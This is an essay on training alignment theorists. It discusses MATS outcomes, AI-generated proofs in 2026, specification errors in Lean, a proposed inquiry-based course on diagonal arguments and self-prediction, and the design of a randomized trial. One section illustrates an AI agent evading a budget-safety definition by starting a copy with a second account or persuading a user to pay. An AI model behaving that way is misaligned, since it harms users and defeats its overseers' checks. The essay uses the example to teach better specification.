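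A review published with the essay was sympathetic, but the reviewer thought that training programmes in AI and in rationality had typically worked mostly by selection. Instructors at one organisation had complained that they could find people who already had the "spark" but couldn't give it to anyone else. The reviewer had heard that graduate school does train people in research, but not in research aimed at a particular goal, where people have to notice their own confusion about how to approach the goal.

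As a compromise, the review also suggests selecting for one property that is rare and hard to teach, then training the rest. The Intensive does roughly this by selecting for mathematics and teaching alignment. But mathematical strength may not be the right property to select for. Weber's doctoral students were much better than undergraduates at choosing an approach to a proof, presumably at least partly because of practice. Recognising that a question matters, or that a definition fails to capture what people care about, may be rarer and harder to teach.

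An organisation that wants more researchers by next year will usually get them faster by selecting people who are nearly ready than by training people. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS listed better filtering of applicants first among its planned changes. But programmes that select nearly ready people compete for the same candidates, so selection may improve one programme's alumni without giving the field any more good researchers. Effective training increases the total number.

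### What the alumni figures leave open

Most graduates of the larger programmes seem to stay in the field. When it advertised its summer 2026 fellowship, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the area. Its 446 fellows had also co-authored more than 150 papers.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), an earlier survey, reports that 78% of respondents from the first four programmes were doing alignment research or similar work. But only 72 people responded, 46% of those who had taken part in the programmes. The true figure for all participants could be anywhere from about 36%, if no non-respondents were doing such work, to about 90%, if all of them were. People who leave a field are probably less likely to fill in a survey about it, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

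Suppose the true figure is 80%. We would still need to know how many would have worked in AI safety without MATS. Applicants already want to do this work, and one good enough to beat 17 others has a decent chance of finding another way in. If 60% would have ended up in the field anyway, MATS increased the share by 20 percentage points. It might also have helped that 60% start earlier or do better work, but these figures don't measure that.

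In a later survey about how MATS had helped its alumni, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor (MATS, 2026). Skills were the most common answer, but the other three had 75 mentions in total. A résumé and a reference can get someone a job without making them better at research. They can also help employers find people who were already good, which is valuable but isn't training.

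The same survey found that 70% of the 10 respondents whose latest cohort was 4.0 had published something since MATS, compared with 33% of the 18 from cohort 8.1. Both groups were small, and the later one had had much less time to publish, so the difference doesn't show that the programme got worse. The employment figures are even less usable, because 94% of cohort 8.1 supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab.

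Measurements taken during a programme avoid some of these problems. In winter 2023–24, MATS had alumni grade participants' research plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. If the alumni had also graded plans the same participants wrote before arriving, without knowing which plans were which, the difference in scores would have been some evidence of improvement. It still wouldn't have shown that the programme caused the improvement, because people might get better at writing plans during any ten weeks of full-time research.

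The alumni data are even weaker evidence about theoretical work. More than half of the presentations in that cohort were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems, which is mostly experimental. A programme could prepare people very well for interpretability research and poorly for theoretical work such as defining "wanting", or the reverse, and the published totals would look the same.

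## Which mathematical skills to train when AI can prove theorems

Iliad selects applicants for mathematical strength, and a Moore-method class would mostly train one part of it, the ability to prove a given statement. AI became extremely good at this during 2026. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of new results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to approximate solutions. In November, Anthropic's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Both companies then proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that such proofs now routinely come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

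Someone who starts training for theoretical alignment today will therefore probably never be the best available prover of a clearly stated theorem, but they may still have other reasons to learn to prove things.

### How theorists now divide the work with AI

In the same week as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding the links with the smallest total weight that connect all the points of a network. The problem had been open for decades. In their account, which Aaronson quotes, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and the three researchers carefully checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it. Another paper from that month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), credits OpenAI's models with a smaller role, helping with some of the proofs and with the writing. The researchers also released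 Lean files for the main results.

Clarifying an AI's proof can be hard. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, read the proof the night it came out. In messages published in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she calls the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model for a sensible statement of what one component did, it had to combine claims from all over the paper. She could ask for that only because she knew what such a statement should look like.

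In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a conversation from March, the mathematician Terence Tao splits research into posing problems, thinking of strategies, choosing between them, carrying them out, checking the result and explaining it. In the network paper, AI thought of the strategy and largely carried it out. Lean can now do much of the checking. The problem was already famous, so nobody had to pose it, and the researchers mostly had to explain the result. In agent foundations, posing the problem is a large part of the work, because nobody has defined "wanting" well enough to prove theorems about it.

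Somebody also has to decide what a result means. In late November a physicist claimed to have a quantum theory of gravity in a paper written with help from AI. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, objects that the paper solves none of the major problems that stalled this approach in the 1980s, but sidesteps a few and assumes away or omits the rest. Checking the algebra line by line would not reveal the omitted problems.

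### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Suppose a developer wants to prove that an AI agent never spends more than its budget. Let b be the budget and s the amount spent, both in whole dollars. The developer defines the money left as b − s and calls the agent safe if b − s ≥ 0.

This can go wrong in Lean, even though it looks right. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, lists a common trap: subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0. An agent that spends $15 from a budget of $10 has 10 − 15 = 0 dollars left, and 0 ≥ 0, so it counts as safe. A one-line proof shows that every other agent counts as safe too, and Lean accepts it because the conclusion follows from the definitions. *Lean Atlas* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch "semantic hallucination". Other common causes are a missing assumption or a misplaced "for all".

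The developer can fix this by defining safe as s ≤ b. But s might count only payments from the agent's own account. If the agent starts a copy of itself with a second account, or talks a user into paying, it could cost people $1,000 while s stays at 10. This error occurs because the definition leaves out something the developer cared about, not because of Lean's conventions.

AI can help find the first error. The developer could ask it to prove that *every* agent is safe, and if it succeeds, the definition is useless. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that automatic searches for counterexamples effectively expose faulty specifications. AI could also suggest ways around the corrected definition, such as the second account, but somebody still has to decide whether a given case should count as overspending.

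*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise its formal specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended. The team had a fairly good idea of what an operating system should do, whereas a theorist who tries to define "wanting" has much less to compare a definition with. A wrong definition may also do more harm in alignment than in pure mathematics, because people might rely on a correct theorem about the wrong property and deploy a dangerous system.

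### Whether people still learn judgement by proving things

In *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, a March 2026 essay, the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth argue for continuing to prove things by hand. They had used AI to write a 50-page paper in three weeks instead of several months. They argue that doctoral students learn to judge which approaches are promising and which questions are interesting by spending years on the details of technical arguments. People need this judgement to use AI well, but students who ask AI for their proofs may never acquire it. Kearns and Roth therefore suggest making junior researchers write papers without AI, much as children learn arithmetic without calculators, and perhaps teaching them to use AI in a separate track.

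They found that about a quarter of AI's proofs were wrong, and argued that users therefore had to be able to spot errors. That reason has weakened since then, because Lean now catches errors in any proof that comes with a formal version. But Lean can't check whether a theorem is worth proving, so their argument about judgement still holds.

That argument rests on how today's experts learned. They all learned by proving things themselves because there was no alternative, so their experience can't show that nothing else would work. The trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which students did worse after practising with ordinary ChatGPT, gives the argument some support, but it tested school mathematics rather than research judgement.

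An alignment theorist at AIXI Labs reaches a similar view in *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*. The theorist doubts that a machine giving yes-or-no answers to every open conjecture would speed up the lab's work much, because the ideas for the next conjectures come from the proofs. A machine that supplied full proofs would help more, but the theorist worries that reading proofs would give the lab's research fellows much less practice at thinking with the theory than writing them does.

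Some younger mathematicians describe this loss in themselves. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. One said that each time they let AI explain a paper instead of struggling through it, the struggle was harder the next time. Another said they rarely get stuck any more but have overlooked some obvious points that AI didn't suggest, and find it hard to look for a sixth idea after AI has given them five.

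Others reported benefits. One now spends less time on small details and more on formulating problems and seeing how the pieces fit together, but expects AI to overtake them at that too within a year or two. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the written comments and did not count how many people held each view. The comments are good evidence that these experiences occur, but they don't show how common they are.

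### Training people to formulate, check and interpret

If AI can supply the proofs, training could concentrate on the other tasks. In their essay, Kearns and Roth hope for a research culture that values taste, choice of problems and modelling over technical skill for its own sake, so they disagree with this view mainly about how beginners should develop those abilities. In the conversation with OpenAI, Tao says mathematicians need to become much better at stating goals precisely, because AI can fulfil a goal to the letter and still miss most of what made the problem worth solving. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course in autumn 2026, already reflects this emphasis by including "assumption audits" among its topics.

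Alignment has plenty of work of this kind. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion about recruiting mathematicians, one commenter gives the example of reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Before anyone can build a theory of such reasoning, they need a list of properties the theory should satisfy, and the commenter thinks making that list requires philosophical progress.

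AI could make formulation easier to practise. A student used to need days to find out that a proposed definition had no interesting consequences, or applied to everything. With AI to attempt the proofs, they might test several in an afternoon, though they would still need enough experience to think of good tests.

The main objection to this plan is that formulation may not stay a human task for long. In February 2026, the blog Computational Complexity quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer as saying that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with a genuinely new idea. Eight months later, Moshkovitz wrote that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture "invents a completely new bizarre code". AI now also formulates open problems. According to a mathematician in the online discussion, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages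 of them for a new collection for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety.

A long list of problems is not much use until someone works out which ones matter, and in March Tao thought only human experts could judge a proposed definition or strategy. That may also change. For now, it is safer to expect AI to need help deciding what people want from a system than proving a theorem about it.

### Whether human training still repays its time

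Some people doubt that theoretical training is worth much. According to *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asked at an Iliad conference whether any alignment agenda was held up by an unsolved mathematical problem. The essay concedes that nobody there could explain how to make superintelligent AI safe even with a machine that proves theorems on request. It defends mathematics as a source of ideas, but warns that people can forget what they were looking for when they find an interesting problem.

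In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter who enjoys mathematics thinks it is probably good training for alignment because it teaches useful ways of thinking, but would not spend most of the training time on it. Another would rather mathematicians work on preventing anyone from building superintelligence soon and on enhancing human intelligence. Both offer informal opinions without data on training.

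This objection is stronger the longer the training takes. Suppose a person does no research during a course of m months, and the course then raises their useful output by half. They need another 2m months to make up for the lost time, so the course increases their total output only if their work remains useful for more than 3m months from the start. That is three months for a one-month course and 15 years for a five-year doctorate. (Someone who could do no useful research without the training gives up no research by taking it, so they benefit as soon as they start contributing.) If AI may replace human theorists within a few years, this is a strong argument against long training but a very weak one against a course of a few weeks.

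In the survey of young mathematicians by Brandenberger and colleagues, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The question did not cover their reasons, though the survey was about AI. Brandenberger and colleagues recruited respondents through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and say that the survey is not rigorous data collection. Worried people may have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, almost everyone replied before OpenAI released its results on 6 October, so the figure might be higher now. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety. If many others do the same, training programmes will have more strong provers to choose from and less reason to spend time teaching proof.

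### Proof courses that use AI or Lean

Matthias Kawski, who teaches inquiry-based proof courses at Arizona State University, began using ChatGPT's mistakes in class in 2023. Students had been reluctant to criticise one another's proofs because they didn't want to hurt anyone's feelings, but they criticised ChatGPT much more freely. In one example, ChatGPT gave a confident but false proof that every continuous function extends continuously to the edge of its domain. The claim fails for 1/x on the positive numbers, which grows without limit near 0.

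Kawski, in *ChatGPT and AI Enhancing Undergrad Math*, called this opportunity "perhaps fleeting", and by late 2026 it had largely passed. A project at the University of British Columbia also set out to design exercises in which students correct AI's errors. Teachers can save old AI mistakes or ask an AI to make deliberate ones, but these have become less representative of the mistakes researchers will meet. A correct proof of the wrong theorem, such as the one about the agent's budget, would be better practice.

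Another of Kawski's exercises has remained more useful. Students study which square boards they can tile with L-shaped pieces made of three squares, and they must define "board" and "tile" themselves. A 3 × 3 board would need three pieces, but each piece covers at most one of the four corners, so no tiling exists. If a student's definition doesn't forbid overlaps, four pieces can cover the board and the theorem is false. Students learn from this small example how much a theorem depends on its definitions.

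There is little evidence on what students learn in such courses. *Gen AI in Proof-Based Math Courses* (Klawa, Rajpal and Thomas, 2025) reports 19 survey responses from three online courses that allowed AI. In eight responses the student had not used it, and in seven the student considered using it cheating. Students who used it mostly looked up concepts and earlier results. CAUSE's *Proof AI-ds* describes assignments in which students fill in the missing steps of a proof before ChatGPT may coach them, but the teachers judged the results from students' reflections, a survey and course evaluations.

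Proof assistants, which check formal proofs, have somewhat better evidence. *The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course* (Otte, Bos and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 80 first-year students at Utrecht University. Waterproof accepts proofs in a restricted form of ordinary English. On a quiz in the second week, the 16 students who had used it actively announced a new case 4.3 times on average, compared with 2.8 times for students in groups without it. They were also more likely to name a specific object when proving that one existed. Their grades were not significantly better after adjustment for earlier results. Students chose whether to use Waterproof, and few continued after the third week.

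Waterproof requires these explicit steps, so the students seem to have carried the habit over to paper. It could still be useful when AI does the proving, because someone used to stating every case is more likely to ask what happens when s is larger than b.

Full proof assistants are harder to teach with. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) notes that students must first learn the language, and that built-in commands may solve steps the students can't do by hand. In an earlier study it describes, some students said Lean had improved their understanding of rigour, while others complained about the syntax and lack of time. *LeanTutor* (2026) avoids the syntax problem by letting students write in ordinary language and hiding the Lean version. This is sensible for learning to write proofs, but students lose the chance to practise reading formal definitions and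 noticing errors in them.

### Which inquiry activities practise these skills

No study has compared IBL activities by how well they prepare people to work with AI, so the last column is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Activity | What students practise | Value when AI can prove theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a given theorem at home | Finding proofs | Mostly indirect, as a way to develop judgement |
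| Criticising a proof at the board | Judging arguments | High for informal arguments, low for proofs Lean has checked |
| Dropping hypotheses and building counterexamples | Testing statements and definitions | High |
| Deciding which statements on a list are true | Judging conjectures | Moderate, since AI can often settle them |
| Turning an informal idea into a definition | Formulating | High |
| Presenting a proof and answering questions | Explaining | High |

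The strict Moore method includes all of these except turning an informal idea into a definition, which belongs to inquiry-oriented teaching, but it spends most of its time on the first. Jones's habit of testing every hypothesis is easy to add to any course and applies directly to specifications. A student who asks what happens if the word "odd" is removed from the theorem about n² − 1 can ask in the same way what happens if an agent has two accounts.

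Khanna, Putterman and Song took a long proof that none of them had thought of, verified it and rewrote it so that others could understand it. Few IBL courses give students practice at this. In class, students present their own proofs or follow a classmate's, and these are usually short. Moore's ban on reading would rule out the exercise.

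## A course design and a trial to test it

An IBL unit for alignment researchers should have students defend proofs in class every day, as Moore's students did, and also practise formulating definitions and questions. For people who already have mathematics degrees, the unit could run for three hours each weekday morning over four weeks, or 60 hours in total. A programme like the Iliad Intensive could then keep its afternoons for other topics.

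Each class would have 12 people in three groups of four. Selden and Selden think a teacher can write suitable notes for a graduate class about this size. Participants would spend the first two weeks proving theorems they are given, the third writing and criticising definitions, and the fourth working on their own questions. Some of these choices have experimental support, and others are guesses.

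| Choice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Self-explanation training on the first day | Experiments with mathematics undergraduates |
| A complete proof at the start of an unfamiliar subject | Experiments on worked examples, few of them about proofs |
| An attempt first, then an explanation | Experiments, mostly on school or introductory topics |
| Work in groups before presenting | The same experiments, and Selden and Selden's experience |
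| The smallest useful hint | Teachers' experience |
| A count of who speaks | A correlation across 20 classrooms |
| No AI during a first attempt at a proof | Trials in school mathematics |
| Half the time on definitions and questions | Judgement |
| Four weeks of three-hour mornings | Judgement |

### When to help, and who speaks

Groups would work on each theorem for at least half an hour without help. A group still stuck would then get the smallest hint that gives it something new to try. The teacher should write down every hint, as a rough measure of each group's independence.

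Selden and Selden warn that every intervention takes away a student's chance to succeed without it. They prefer to prepare students for a hard step by putting an easier theorem that needs the same idea earlier in the notes. If nobody has a proof by the next morning, the teacher should present one, starting from the groups' failed attempts, as in productive failure.

The teacher would draw lots to decide who presents a group's proof, so all four members have to understand it. Anyone who has spoken much less than the others would get the next open question. The Proofs Project's *Guiding Tenets*, written at Virginia Tech, recommend that a teacher suggest a few norms on the first day and let the class negotiate the rest. A good norm to suggest is that critics must identify the exact line where an argument fails.

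In the first two weeks, participants could use AI for reading, but not for proofs they are still working on. From the third week, they could also use it for proofs, because the exercise is then to find a definition worth proving something about.

### From Cantor's theorem to the halting problem

The first sequence is about diagonal arguments, which come up often in agent foundations. *Fixed Point Discussion* identifies the same pattern in the halting problem, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and an obstacle to agents trusting their own reasoning. Many participants will already know Cantor's theorem, but fewer will know the general theorem behind it, which William Lawvere published in 1969. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) gives full proofs of the results below.

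The notes begin with a small case. Let A = {1, 2, 3}, and let f(1) = {1, 2}, f(2) = {1, 3} and f(3) = {3}. Groups look for a subset of A that f misses, and then for a rule that finds one for any f. It helps to write 1 for each number in a subset and 0 for each number not in it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f(2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f(3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are 1, 0, 1. Swapping 0 and 1 gives 0, 1, 0, which is the subset {2}. This subset differs from f(1) in whether it contains 1, from f(2) in whether it contains 2, and from f(3) in whether it contains 3.

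*Theorem 1.* No function maps a set A onto its power set, the set of all subsets of A. ("Onto" means that every subset is f(a) for some a.)

*Proof.* Suppose f is onto. Let D be the set of all x in A that do not belong to f(x). Since f is onto, D = f(d) for some d. If d belongs to D, then by the definition of D it does not belong to f(d), which is D. If d does not belong to D, then it does not belong to f(d), so it belongs to D. Both cases are contradictory.

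A group that tries counting will succeed for finite sets, because a set with n elements has 2ⁿ subsets, but will get stuck on infinite sets. A suitable hint is to ask the group how to write down a missing row without knowing how many rows there are.

The teacher then asks which features of the proof mattered. A subset of A amounts to a function from A to {0, 1}, so f(a)(x) is the entry in row a and column x. D is then the function h(x) = 1 − f(x)(x). All that matters about swapping 0 and 1 is that it changes both values. Participants should try to state a more general theorem themselves before the teacher shows them one.

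*Theorem 2.* If f maps A onto the set of all functions from A to B, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point, meaning some b with g(b) = b.

*Proof.* Let h(a) = g(f(a)(a)). This is a function from A to B, so h = f(c) for some c. Then

f(c)(c) = h(c) = g(f(c)(c)),

so b = f(c)(c) is a fixed point of g.

Theorem 1 follows by taking B = {0, 1} and g(b) = 1 − b, which has no fixed point.

The next step is Jones's assignment of testing the hypotheses, which here means asking for which sets B such an f exists. Suppose B has two different elements, b₀ and b₁. Let g send b₀ to b₁ and everything else to b₀. Then g has no fixed point, so by Theorem 2 there is no such f. The hypothesis therefore holds only when B has exactly one element (and A has at least one), and in that case the conclusion is trivial. Someone who proved Theorem 2 and stopped there might not notice that it guarantees fixed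 points only in one-element sets. For ordinary sets, the theorem is mainly useful for showing that no such f exists. It can have more uses when "all functions" is replaced by a smaller collection, such as the computable functions.

*Theorem 3.* There is no program H that always stops and correctly reports whether program p halts on input x.

*Proof.* Number the programs, and let their inputs be numbers. Suppose H exists, and define F(p, x) by first running H on p and x. If H reports that p does not halt, output 0. If H reports that p halts, run p on x, then output 1 if the result is 1 and 0 otherwise. F always halts. Its rows include every computable function from the numbers to {0, 1}, because if program c computes such a function, row c of F is that function.

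At this point a participant may write "apply Theorem 2 with g(b) = 1 − b". This leaves a gap, because Theorem 2 requires the rows to include *all* functions to {0, 1}, and these rows include only the computable ones. Classmates should catch this. If nobody does, the teacher can ask which function h the proof of Theorem 2 used. Here it is h(p) = 1 − F(p, p), which is computable because F is. So h is row c for some c, and F(c, c) = 1 − F(c, c), which is impossible because F(c, c) is 0 or 1.

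A good follow-up question is why a program that runs any p on any x does not lead to the same contradiction. Without H, the program may run forever, so there may be no diagonal value to swap.

The notes then list statements without revealing which are true, as Moore's did. Higuchi proves that some program outputs its own number on every input, and that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program always outputs 0. The first result helps with the next task because it suggests that an agent can contain a description of itself.

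### Defining an agent that predicts its own action

In the third week, each group has to define what it means for an agent to predict its own action, then find what is wrong with another group's definition.

A likely first attempt requires the agent to output a prediction and then act as predicted. A stone labeled "I will lie still" meets this requirement, as does a program that chooses an action and prints it as a prediction just before acting.

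A group might then require the prediction to come from a general method P, which takes a description of any agent and its situation and outputs the correct action in advance. But if agents can run P, one of them can run it on its own description and do the opposite, choosing action 1 if P outputs 0 and action 0 if P outputs 1. P is therefore wrong about this agent, and since the argument applies to any P, nothing satisfies the definition. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) constructs an agent like this, using the same diagonal argument as Theorem 3.

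The physicist Seth Lloyd makes a related argument in *A Turing test for free will* (2013). As *Free agency and determinism* (2021) summarises it, any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decision itself.

Critics in the class should notice that an agent might still predict itself correctly nearly all the time, even though no method works for every agent. Scott Aaronson makes another objection in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Someone could seal a prediction in an envelope until the agent has acted, and the agent can't defy a prediction it hasn't seen. A definition therefore has to specify who sees the prediction and when.

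A third attempt might use probabilities. Let p be the predicted probability that the agent does 1, and suppose that an agent who knows p does 1 with probability g(p). The prediction is correct if g(p) = p. If g(p) = 1 − p, the agent becomes less likely to do 1 as p rises, and the correct prediction is 1/2. Every continuous g has a correct prediction, because g(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it must equal 0 somewhere. But an agent that always does 1 when p is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise, has no correct prediction.

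This definition is better, but the stone still satisfies it with p = 0, because the prediction has to be accurate but the agent doesn't have to be the one who made it. The teacher can't supply the right definition but can give every group the same test cases, including the stone, the contrary agent and the sealed envelope.

Participants would read published work only after this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines agents that have beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. These agents predict their own actions and observations, and their predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among their hypotheses.

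The class can also argue about what follows from this definition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If one of these agents played against an exact copy, it would treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's, and so could cooperate where standard game theory recommends defecting. Some participants may think a definition of self-prediction shouldn't determine how an agent plays games.

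Participants can also turn assumptions in published work into questions. For example, the most direct way to make AIXI predict itself is to use its universal prior for actions as well as observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people had usually assumed this would fail but had not proved it.

### From given theorems to chosen questions

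Choosing a question from nothing is hard, so students start the fourth week by changing someone else's. A good example is an open problem Scott Garrabrant posed in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), which continues naturally from Theorem 2.

In this problem, each agent in a space X observes one other agent and then takes action 1 with some probability. An agent's policy is a continuous function from X to the interval [0, 1]. The question is whether there is an X in which every such function is some agent's policy and policies vary continuously from agent to agent. A diagonal argument does not rule this out, although participants who have just proved Theorem 1 may expect it to. The argument needs a continuous function g from [0, 1] to itself with no fixed point, and none exists.

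Garrabrant and others then varied the problem. With a circle in place of [0, 1], no such space exists, because rotating a circle moves every point. Sam Eisenstat showed that there is also no space in which agents and policies match up one to one, continuously in both directions. Garrabrant (2017) posed a stronger version of the original problem. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* replaces continuity with a form of computability and answers the question "in spirit". In 2020 a mathematician claimed to have proved that no space solves the original problem, in *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*.

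A reader also questioned the motivation. In matching pennies, a guessing game, the best response jumps when the opponent's probability of playing heads passes 1/2, so continuous agents can't play it perfectly. The contrary agent from the previous week jumps in the same way.

Participants would make similar changes to Theorem 2 or to a definition from the third week. They could restrict the functions, strengthen the conclusion, or replace an assumption that doesn't suit the purpose. Each person would then choose one question and write a page on what would count as an answer and why it would matter for alignment. They should search the literature first, which Moore would not have allowed. Finally, their classmates would try to show that the question is trivial, already answered or irrelevant.

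### How to run the trial

Nobody knows whether this unit would work better than good lectures. A calculus trial at Florida International University is a useful model for finding out. Kramer, Fuller and colleagues describe it in *Establishing a New Standard of Care for Calculus Students*. Students enrolled in sections of 80 without seeing the instructor's name, and the researchers then split each section at random into an active-learning class and a lecture class. Students in the active classes scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on shared exam questions, which evaluators marked without knowing which class each student had been in.

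The trial had weaknesses, however. Teachers were not randomly assigned, and the active classes had undergraduate assistants as part of the method. The analysis also left out the roughly one-fifth of the 1,019 students who had dropped or changed sections by the end of the first week.

For the alignment unit, a programme would admit 24 people by its usual standard and give them an entry test. It would pair people with similar scores and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair joins the IBL class. Everyone would agree beforehand to accept either class, to avoid a selection effect.

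The other class would get clear lectures on the same theorems and on published definitions, followed by exercises with written feedback. Both classes would have 60 hours, the same number of staff and no homework, and participants would log any extra work. Teachers would switch formats with each cohort, so that a gifted teacher didn't always help the same format.

At the end, everyone would have three supervised hours to prove theorems, without AI, in an area neither class had covered. The test would provide the definitions. In a second test, they would have two hours and access to AI to turn a vague requirement, such as "an assistant should not manipulate its user", into a definition. They would test the definition on cases and describe what it leaves out.

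Two graders would mark each answer without knowing the person's name or class. Beforehand, they should agree on some cases that a good definition must classify correctly. Otherwise, they may reward the style of one class.

After one year and again after two, outside researchers would read each person's best work with the name removed, along with a short account of who chose the question and how much help the person received. The analysis must include everyone who was randomised, even those who left the course or the field.

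### How many people it would need

Suppose each group has n people. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of √(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of this, the true effect d must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So

d = 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 15.7/d².

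This formula treats everyone as independent, but classmates share a teacher and influence one another. Kramer and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.14, meaning that about 14% of the variation left after their adjustments was between classes and teachers. With 12 people in a class, a correlation this large means the trial needs 1 + 11 × 0.14 = 2.54 times as many people.

| True effect | Where an effect this size appeared | People per group | Cohorts of 24 | Cohorts, allowing for shared classes |
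|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Reported cognitive gains in Colorado | about 272 | 23 | 58 |
| 0.5 | Active learning in general | 63 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.77 | The calculus trial | 27 | 3 | 6 |

The middle row reflects a review by Freeman (2014), which found that active learning raised performance by just under half a standard deviation compared with lecturing. That is probably optimistic here, because the lecture class would also get exercises and feedback. The organisers should decide in advance which test matters most. If they count both tests equally and halve the significance level to compensate, they need 76 people per group instead of 63 to detect an effect of 0.5.

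Measuring the effect on research output requires a larger trial. Suppose 30% of the lecture group and 45% of the IBL group go on to produce work that outside researchers judge to be good. Detecting this difference would take about 160 people per group, before adjusting for students being taught in the same classes.

Iliad could reach these numbers. Its cohorts grew from about 16 people in April 2026 to about 37 in August, and it hopes to run cohorts in both London and the Bay Area every month in 2027. At two cohorts a month, 14 cohorts would take seven months and 58 would take almost two and a half years.

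### What small cohorts can do instead

A single cohort can't give a reliable answer, but several can if they all use the same tests and randomise in the same way. The analysis should compare the two classes within each cohort and then average the differences. It shouldn't compare an IBL cohort in one month with a lecture cohort in another, because the applicant pool changes. Iliad had ten times as many applicants for September as for April.

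In a second design, everyone would learn one topic by inquiry and another by lecture. Half the participants would study diagonal arguments by inquiry and bandit problems by lecture, and the other half would do the reverse. Each person then serves as their own comparison, and differences in difficulty between the topics cancel out. If participants' scores on the two topics have a correlation of r, the trial needs about 15.7(1 − r)/d² people in total, where d is the effect size. With r = 0.5 and d = 0.5, it needs 32 people instead of 126, again before allowing for shared classes.

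This design can only test how well people learn a topic. Someone who gets used to challenging every line of a proof in the first fortnight will probably keep doing it in the second, which would hide some of the benefit. And since everyone gets both kinds of teaching, we can't tell from their later research which kind helped.

A programme could also compare applicants just above its admission cutoff with those just below, who should be nearly as good. This tests the whole programme against whatever rejected applicants do instead, so it can't compare IBL with lectures. It also needs many more people than a randomised trial. NCEE's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) gives 2.75 times as many when scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is in the middle. A later analysis of four real studies, *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity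 Designs in Education*, found 9 to 17 times as many. For an effect of 0.5, that means about 350 people by the first estimate and 1,100 to 2,100 by the second.

A lottery would be much more efficient. The organisers would admit the strongest applicants, reject the weakest, and draw lots among those they can't confidently rank. Application scores predicted later performance rather poorly at MATS, so there should be plenty of applicants in the lottery group.

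### Costs and objections

Most of the money would be spent even without a trial, because Iliad already gives each participant in the Intensive a $5,000 travel and housing allowance, which comes to $1.68 million for 336 people in 14 cohorts. The trial would mainly add staff time. One lecturer could teach all 24 people in a cohort, but the trial needs two classes, which adds 60 teaching hours per cohort and 840 over 14 cohorts, not counting preparation. If everyone attempts five proofs and two graders each spend ten minutes on every proof, grading takes another 560 hours.

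Teachers are already scarce. Iliad has been using its research fellows to help teach the Intensive, and few of them are likely to have run a class like this. Selden and Selden warn that writing the notes may take a lot of time, because a teacher has to adjust them to what the class can already prove. They suggest building a database of theorems that records which abilities each proof requires.

Even if IBL does better in the trial, it may not be the better use of teachers' time. Over the four weeks, a class of 12 takes five teaching hours per participant, whereas a lecture course for 60 people takes one. The trial keeps class sizes equal to isolate the effect of the teaching method, so organisers would still have to decide whether the gain is worth five times the teaching time per participant.

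The two classes would probably also discuss proofs with each other, since they would live and eat together for a month. Anything the lecture group learned this way would make the measured difference smaller. Separate buildings would help, but participants would lose some of the company they came for.

The most serious objection to a trial is that a result that arrives in 2029 may be useless if AI has taken over most theoretical work by then. This is a good reason not to delay any course for a trial. But randomising people within courses that are going ahead anyway delays nobody, and each cohort's test results would be ready within weeks. Organisers could plan one early analysis after six cohorts, with a stricter significance threshold because they would analyse the data twice.

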